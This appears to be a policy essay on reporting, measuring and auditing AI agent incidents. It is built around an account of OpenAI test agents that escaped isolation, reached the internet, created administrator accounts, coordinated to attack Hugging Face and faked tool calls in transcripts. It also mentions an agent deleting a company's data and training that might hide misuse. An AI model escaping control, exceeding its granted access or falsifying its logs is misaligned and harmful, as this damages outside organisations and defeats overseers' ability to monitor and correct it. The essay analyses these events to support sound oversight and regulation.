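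Ezell and colleagues recommend giving investigators activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools so they can find such causes. They distinguish what belongs in a report from what companies should keep and provide on request, which helps with confidentiality. For example, a first report could state that an agent used a credential nobody meant it to have. The company would keep the credential's details and the agent's full reasoning in its records and share them only if an investigator needed them.

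The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria meant to let countries describe incidents in the same way across many sectors. A common format makes incidents easier to count and compare, but a form that also has to cover faulty medical scanners is unlikely to include many questions about an agent's credentials. Reports of agent incidents probably need a short supplement on access.

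Arnold and Llerena list questions that a good report on the Hugging Face incident would answer, including how OpenAI detected the breach, whether similar events had happened before and how quickly the company alerted those affected. The table combines some of their questions with others about access, and SB 53 does not require a direct answer to any of them.

| Question | What OpenAI has disclosed |
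|---|---|
| What access did the company mean to grant? | Isolated test computers and an internal software service, which many tasks reached with the same shared credential |
| What could the agents in fact reach? | The internet, parts of OpenAI's research systems and, through them, other companies' systems |
| What access did they use? | A dated list of the main events |
| How did the company find out? | An alert on 19 July, after earlier alerts that didn't lead it to stop the tests for good |
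| Had anything similar happened before? | Yes, from May onwards |
| When did it tell those affected? | Hugging Face on 20 July; no full list of dates for the others |
| What instructions did the agents have? | Not the exact prompt, according to Forlini |
| What access has it since removed? | The shared credential, accounts that the agents had created, and connections between test systems and the internet |

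An agent can leave behind accounts, keys or copies of data that remain usable after its task ends, and another agent may find them. On 20 July, for example, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. An incident isn't over until the company confirms that it has removed such access, even if the agent responsible is no longer running.

The difference between the first two answers is the most useful information for other companies. A log of the agents' actions would show what they did at Hugging Face, but not that OpenAI had intended them to have no internet access, or that a shared credential made it harder to limit any one task. Without comparing the two answers, another developer couldn't tell whether its own tests had the same weakness.

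OpenAI could hardly have answered all these questions by 21 July, a day after it learned of its involvement. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report once the company has dealt with the incident. Some details would have to come even later, since OpenAI identified and shut down one more version of the model family on 29 July. A fixed set of questions would still help, because a company could mark some of them "not yet known" and officials would know what to ask about next.

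### The case for reporting near misses

The events of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July were all near misses by SB 53's standard. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

If California had required reports of near misses, a 15-day deadline starting on 27 June would have expired on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the intrusion began. This is a good argument for a short deadline for a first notice, but an early notice might not have prevented the attack. Cal OES has no power under SB 53 to stop a test, and OpenAI's own responders, who knew far more, had just decided that the test could continue.

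A reporting duty can make a company assemble its own evidence even if officials do little with the report, and this might have been the greater benefit at OpenAI. To file a report, someone would have had to connect what the research team saw in May with what the responders saw in June, and a senior employee would probably have had to approve it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its leaders did not have this combined information on 5 July.

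Near misses also show which problems several companies share. METR has collected 44 cases in which agents from leading AI companies escaped from tests, invented results or did things their users didn't want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such events systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the investigations. Its collection can't show how common these events are, because it depends on what companies and researchers chose to reveal.

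### Too many reports

If every blocked command counted as a near miss, a regulator would receive more reports than it could handle. OpenAI examined millions of model runs when it looked back for misbehaviour after the incident. Even if only one in 10,000 contained something worth noting, that company alone would have hundreds of cases to report. Most would be of little interest on their own, and staff reading them all might miss an important one.

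Arnold and Llerena would match the burden of reporting to the seriousness of the event. The law could require short reports for many kinds of event, and use the narrow definitions in today's laws only for more demanding disclosures. They also favour periodic reports for less urgent events, and would let companies combine and anonymise some of them.

Access provides a fairly clear way to decide which agent incidents need individual reports. A company could report an event individually if an agent affected a system outside the company without permission, or obtained a credential that nobody meant it to have. It could count the attempts that its controls blocked and send the totals every few months. The internet access in May, the takeover of the software service in July and the false police tip would qualify for individual reports, while a request for a forbidden file that returned an error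 message would only be included in the totals.

This line has two weaknesses. A blocked attempt can be more alarming than a successful one if the agent showed new abilities, so companies would also need to report surprising behaviour, which is harder to define. And since the state laws cover only frontier developers, the deletion at PocketOS would still go unreported unless Anthropic learned of it and was legally required to report what its customers' agents had done.

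Totals would also be easy to misread. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more near misses than one that barely checks, and could appear more dangerous. OpenAI expects its new monitoring to catch misbehaviour that its old systems missed, so its numbers might rise even as its controls improve. Companies should therefore state, with each total, how much activity they checked and how.

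### Protecting candour without excusing harm

Companies that voluntarily disclose incidents can suffer for it. After OpenAI published its account, California's attorney general announced an investigation, members of Congress demanded records, and California later sued. When KQED wrote about the incident in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Others may have had none, or may have chosen not to disclose them. Mandatory reporting would reduce this disadvantage, because companies could no longer avoid scrutiny just by staying silent. That may be part of why OpenAI supports a stronger law.

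One solution would be to keep near-miss reports confidential and bar officials from basing fines on them. Engineers might then describe their mistakes more frankly, but a company could also use the system to protect itself from the consequences of serious negligence. If such a rule had applied without limits on 27 June, OpenAI might have reported the agents' activity, continued the test and later argued that the state couldn't use the report against it.

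A fairer rule would bar officials from penalising a company for what it wrote about a near miss, but let them investigate using other evidence if the company ignored the danger and someone was harmed. This protection would not cover incidents that affected outsiders, and the company would have to tell those outsiders directly.

Penalties for staying silent would also need to be higher. Under California's law, a large developer that fails to report a critical safety incident risks a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which is trivial compared with the lawsuits and lost customers that an honest report might bring. Keeping near-miss reports confidential would narrow that gap, as would higher penalties for concealment if someone could find out that an incident had taken place.

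## What should a monitoring regime track?

A regulator can't interpret the total number of near misses without knowing how many agents were running and what they could access. It therefore has to choose which unit to count and which facts to collect about each one.

### What to count

The size of the Hugging Face intrusion depends on the unit, since it can be counted as one incident, two models, about 700 agents or about 17,600 actions. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the test. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face found about 17,600 automated actions in its own analysis.

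| Unit | What the count is good for | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Comparing how models tend to behave | All differences in access between agents built on the same model |
| Product | Comparing tools and default settings | The accounts each customer has connected |
| Deployment | Recording credentials, limits and approval gates | How many copies are running and what each one does |
| Running agent | Measuring activity and short-term permissions | Credentials that agents share, and who is responsible for them |

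Nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, according to Staufer and colleagues. A count by model would therefore group an assistant that reads one mailbox with the agent that deleted PocketOS's data.

Counting products distinguishes those two agents but misses differences in how two customers set up the same product. The total also depends on what counts as one product. Staufer and colleagues list 30, sometimes combining a company's ready-made agents and its builder platform in a single entry, and they mention another list with more than 600. There must be far more deployments than products. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of 1,993 companies, or over 1,200, were at least experimenting with agents.

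Access is best recorded by deployment, meaning one organisation's use of an agent for one purpose with one set of credentials. Registering every running agent would be impractical, since many finish their work in minutes. The organisation can add the monthly number of runs to the record, which a regulator needs to calculate rates. Agents that share a credential or pass work to each other should count as one deployment, to stop companies from splitting a powerful deployment into several that look harmless.

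This choice also fits the EU's AI Act, which already assigns separate duties to model providers, system providers and deployers. A deployment record could cite the developer's and agent builder's documents instead of repeating them.

### A minimal record

Nine facts would cover most of what a regulator needs to know about a deployment's access. In an invented example, an online furniture shop with 40 staff uses an agent to answer customers. Nannini and colleagues describe such agents as looking up orders, writing replies and processing refunds. The shop writes down what it meant to let the agent do, and then an engineer checks what the agent's credentials permit.

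| Fact | What the shop meant to allow | What the engineer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Systems reached | Order records, payment service, support mailbox | The mailbox login also opens the staff's shared drive |
| Read or write | Read orders, send emails, issue refunds | The agent can also edit and delete orders |
| Spending limit | £100 per refund without approval, £2,000 a day in total | The payment service enforces neither limit |
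| Ability to create credentials or other agents | None | The agent can create new keys for the payment service |
| Reversibility | Staff can restore orders from a backup, but can't recall refunds or emails | The backup can be up to a day old |
| Approval gates | A person approves refunds over £100 | The gate exists only in the agent's written instructions |
| Duration | Until 31 January | The payment key never expires |
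| Logging | The shop keeps every tool call for 90 days | The agent can edit the log |
| Responsible person | Head of customer service | Only the finance director can cancel the payment key |

The middle column lists the shop's granted access, and the right-hand column shows how its effective access differs. If a form covered only granted access, this deployment would look well controlled. The engineer's check matters more, but it can also miss things, such as a key in a file nobody thought to open. The record should therefore include the date and method of the check, and "unknown" should be an acceptable answer.

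An agent's ability to create credentials or other agents deserves particular attention because it can make the other entries unreliable. If the furniture shop cancels the original payment key on 31 January, a key the agent created in December may still work.

The agent's spending needs a daily limit as well as a limit per transaction. If the shop enforced only the £100 limit per transaction, the agent could issue 500 refunds of £99 and give away £49,500 without needing approval.

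Each limit should also be listed with what enforces it, since Nannini and colleagues treat minimizing privileges as something that must happen outside the model. At the furniture shop, the payment service, not the agent's instructions, should enforce the refund limits.

The shop can compare all this with the access the agent has actually used. If the logs show 310 refunds last month and no deleted orders, the shop can probably remove the agent's right to delete orders without disrupting any work. But the shop should use a log that the agent can't edit.

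### A published format

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a machine-readable format for much of this information. The format builds on the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that a company can check for known flaws. Such a list may show that an agent includes a web browser, but not whether the agent can send an email without approval.

AgentRiskBOM's ten groups of fields cover the agent's identity and owner, its model, prompts, tools, memory and data, the software that coordinates its work, its autonomy and approval gates, its links with other agents, its logs, and the origin of the record. A deployer can mark a field as unknown. It can also store a digital fingerprint of a prompt instead of the text, which makes it possible to prove that the prompt has changed without revealing it.

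Dutta and Moharir filled in the format for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands, and tested it in several ways:

| Test | Result | How much it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Do the fields reveal the risks in 52 scenarios, grouped into 14 categories? | Yes for every applicable category, compared with 10.5% for a software list and 20.9% for a list of AI components | Little, because the researchers chose both the fields and the risks |
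| Can software spot 33 changes to the records, such as a new tool or a missing approval gate? | It found and correctly classified all 33 | Computers can reliably compare records, but only if someone has recorded the change |
| Do two scoring formulas agree about risk? | The rankings were similar (a correlation of 0.73), but the risk labels matched only 46% of the time | The labels are too unstable to decide who has legal duties |

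Given the last result, if a law applied only to agents that a formula labelled "High", a company's duties could depend on which formula the regulator chose. Facts such as "can delete customer records without approval" are a safer basis for those duties.

The 13 agents also scored badly on whether investigators could reconstruct an incident. Coding agents averaged 34.6 points out of 100, and agents that mainly search and retrieve documents averaged 21.0. A regulator that required the records needed to reconstruct incidents would probably find many gaps in logging.

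The paper's field groups include no spending limit or end date for access, so a regulator would have to add both. The format also depends on accurate declarations, as Dutta and Moharir acknowledge, so it would probably have missed the stray token at PocketOS.

The format is most useful for tracking changes. Dutta and Moharir use the term "agentic authority drift" for a change in what an agent can do, which can happen even if its model and code stay the same, as when the shopping assistant gained access to a payment service. A deployer that kept its records in this format could detect such changes automatically and notify a regulator.

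### Why misuse counts need a count of opportunities

Suppose two companies each report one case of misuse in a year. If the first gave agents access to payments 50 times and the second 50,000 times, their misuse rates are 2% and 0.002%, but the incident reports alone would make them look equally safe.

An opportunity is a run in which the agent could have misused the type of access in question. For stray credentials, it is a run in which the agent could read a credential nobody meant it to have. Counting runs without such a credential would lower the apparent misuse rate without making any agent safer. For the same reason, the tool calls in Anthropic's study can't serve as the denominator for misuse of production databases.

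Many companies will have detected no misuse, but this doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each opportunity leads to misuse with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent opportunities is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is reasonably large.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 opportunities without misuse, the upper bound on the misuse rate is 0.1%, and after 30 it is about 10%. Thirty clean runs are therefore weak evidence that a company's agents rarely misuse their access. Even if they misused it one time in ten, the company would have about a 4% chance of seeing no misuse in 30 runs.

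These bounds assume that the company detects every misuse. If it detects only half, the bounds double to 0.2% and 20%. In general, the bound is 3 divided by the product of n and the share of misuse that the company detects.

Companies can estimate that share by staging misuse and counting how often their monitoring catches it. If testers staged 40 cases and the monitors caught 20, the best estimate would be 50%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. A cautious company would use 35%, which raises the bound for 3,000 opportunities to nearly 0.3%.

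Outside researchers have begun testing monitors. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic earlier in 2026. These exercises help fix weaknesses, but they don't directly measure the detection rate, because testers look for attacks that will succeed, and real misuse may be easier or harder to catch.

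The formula also requires independent opportunities, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack gave each other assignments, shared what they had learned and recruited new arrivals. Suppose a company runs 3,000 agents in 30 batches of 100 and detects no misuse. If the agents in each batch can communicate, one agent's discovery could lead the others to misuse their permissions. The company should therefore count 30 opportunities, and it can conclude only that misuse probably occurs in fewer than 10% of batches.

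### Why a good record may not carry over

Even a sound bound applies only to agents similar to those counted. Greater access makes new kinds of misuse possible. If the furniture shop's agent read orders for 3,000 runs without incident, the shop would still not know how it behaves with a payment key.

A monitoring regime should also track changes in an agent's ability, since an agent may have a clean record only because it failed to find a way out. At OpenAI, agents reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. A weaker model might have tried just as hard, found nothing and appeared safe. When a company upgrades the model or widens its access, it should start a new count and report the old one separately.

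Training can also make an agent's record look better than its behaviour. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that assessors analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training might suppress evidence of worse misalignment. If a developer trained a model on its past incidents, a fall in detected misuse could mean either that the model behaves better or that it hides misuse better.

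The size of the operation matters as well. With 100,000 opportunities for misuse a day, a bound of 0.1% still allows up to 100 cases daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agents can do, since 100 deleted databases would do far more harm than 100 misdirected emails.

### Which deployments to report

A regulator could require records from every deployer, from a random sample, or only from those whose agents have a certain level of access.

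Full reporting would give the most complete picture if deployers answered accurately, but the regulator would struggle to check 50,000 constantly changing records.

A random sample of 400 would be much cheaper and could estimate, for example, the share of deployments without an approval gate to within about five percentage points. But a sample is a poor way to find rare dangers. If 50 of the 50,000 deployments could move unlimited sums of money, a sample of 400 would have a 67% chance of missing all of them. By the 3/n rule, even if the sample found none, there could still be as many as about 375.

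With a threshold, the regulator can concentrate on the most serious cases. In 2025 METR advised the US government to prepare for the possibility of requiring reports on training runs and deployments "above some threshold of scale". Scale is fairly easy to measure, but a threshold based on access would also catch the small contractor whose agent can enter a power company's network. Such a threshold could apply to any deployment that can do one of the following without a person's approval:

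- create credentials or start other agents with their own access
- irreversibly change or delete another organisation's data
- spend or transfer more than a set amount in a day
- operate critical infrastructure.

The furniture shop's intended settings would fall below this threshold, but its actual settings would exceed it because the agent can create payment keys. The shop could avoid reporting by replacing the key with a narrower one, which would also make the shop safer. This is a considerable advantage over a threshold based on company size, which the shop could avoid only by becoming smaller.

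A weakness of a reporting threshold is that deployers who don't know their agents' effective access will wrongly believe they are exempt. PocketOS might well have been one of them. It is probably best to require reports above the threshold and randomly check a sample of deployments below it. The sample would show how often companies misjudge their agents' access, and the chance of a check would give them a reason to find out what their agents can access.

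### Who should see the information

The regulator doesn't need every detail, and the public needs fewer still. METR has suggested several levels of disclosure for information about frontier models, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. Developers could share some of it only with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Access records could follow the same approach:

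| Who sees it | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | Numbers of deployments by sector and type of access; totals of misuse, opportunities and runs checked; how the regulator verified the figures |
| The regulator and approved assessors | The nine facts for each deployment above the threshold; results of credential checks; the responsible person's contact details |
| The deployer, which must produce it on request | Full logs, prompts, exact network addresses and customers' data |

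Reports should not include passwords or keys. A regulator needs to know that a payment key exists and what it permits, but does not need the key itself.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators examine safety information that is too sensitive to publish, then share evidence and reasoned conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns against relying too heavily on such judgements, arguing that the science of loss-of-control risk is at an early stage and has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. If an auditor simply announces that the risk is acceptable, the public therefore has little basis for assessing that claim.

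Cotra's argument is convincing for judgements about a model's aims, but less convincing for judgements about its access. An engineer can test whether a key opens a database, and two competent engineers should get the same answer. The public can therefore reasonably rely on a confidential check of credentials, as long as the assessors publish how many they checked and how many failed. The public needs much more of the underlying evidence when a company claims that its agents wouldn't misuse their access.

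### Objections to a register

The most serious objection to a central register is that it could show attackers which companies have the most powerful agents. Keeping the register confidential doesn't fully answer this, because attackers may break in. METR, a specialist assessor, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained no sensitive information. The regulator should therefore hold as little as possible. An entry such as "payment service, write access, no approval gate" would still be worth stealing, but much less so than one with network addresses and account names. If the thousands of deployers kept their own detailed records, a single break-in couldn't expose them all.

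Trade secrets are easier to protect. Rivals would learn little from the fact that a shop's agent can issue refunds. A frontier developer has more to lose, but reporting systems only by broad category would conceal most of its plans. In a small sector, even published totals could identify a company, so the regulator could combine small groups before publishing, as statistical agencies commonly do.

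Personal data is mainly a problem in logs, which may contain customers' messages and employees' prompts. Recording the nine facts requires only one person's name, and the public version can leave it out. People who run agents at home should generally be exempt, because a record of their accounts would expose a great deal about them and rarely prevent serious harm.

Small firms could fill in the form fairly quickly, but many of them lack the skill to check effective access, so the furniture shop would probably have to pay someone to do it. Agent builders could do much of this work by filling in the tools and default settings automatically. A threshold would exempt firms whose agents can do little damage. A five-person contractor with access to a power network would still have to pay for a check, which seems fair given what its agent could do.

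The record may also go out of date within days, so a regulator could ask deployers to record only the outer limits of an agent's access. The furniture shop wouldn't need to report raising the refund limit from £80 to £90, but it should report within a few days if the agent gains the ability to create keys. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Companies with high-risk agents therefore already have a reason to keep a history of changes.

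Deployers also depend on agent builders to tell them about these changes. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, many companies' approval gates may have changed without the companies deciding to change them. Builders should have to notify customers when an update widens access or removes a gate.

### How outsiders could check the figures

A company that fills in its own record may make mistakes or leave out embarrassing facts, so someone else must be able to check the record. Outside checks of frontier developers have grown quickly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

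METR's proposal for assessing loss of control would have developers and METR jointly produce evidence on alignment, control, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. The part on control, which matters most for access, examines whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm undetected. Assessors can't determine that without knowing what the agents can reach, so an accurate access record would be a natural starting point.

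Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) cautions in its title against assuming that letting evaluators in is enough. The August investigation of the Hugging Face attack illustrates the problem. A month earlier, METR had described the access that a thorough investigation would need, as The Decoder reported, and OpenAI provided only part of it:

| What METR wanted investigators to have | What OpenAI provided |
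|---|---|
| The ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either |
| Complete records of the agents' work | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were outside the scope |

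OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The investigators first had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them more data each time. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and received a much broader set only on the third visit. Greenblatt reports that the return visits led to substantial revisions. OpenAI deserves credit for the invitations, but outsiders with a fixed deadline would have had to publish conclusions based on the smaller selection.

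OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators state that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that some drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their findings, and their frankness makes the report more credible. Still, an assessor with a legal right to enter would not have to worry about whether companies would keep inviting outsiders.

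The investigators couldn't read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the original agents had faked. The fakes were small and obvious, but they show why an auditor shouldn't rely only on logs that an agent can alter. METR now argues that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as carefully as other critical security systems.

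One of the investigators' methods would work well for access records. To check whether their data was complete, they took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

An auditor could do something similar with a payment company's records by picking 100 random transactions by agents and trying to trace each one to a deployment in the register. If all 100 matched, the 3/n rule would suggest that unregistered deployments made no more than about 3% of such transactions. The payment company would first have to know which customers were agents, and identity credentials would make that easier. To check the register's entries, the auditor could pick registered deployments at random and test what their credentials give access to.

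Neither check would find a forgotten key that no agent has used. To find one, someone has to search the places an agent can read, including old configuration files and shared drives. The deployer can do this far more easily than an outside auditor. The auditor could test the search by hiding a few harmless dummy keys beforehand and counting how many the deployer finds.
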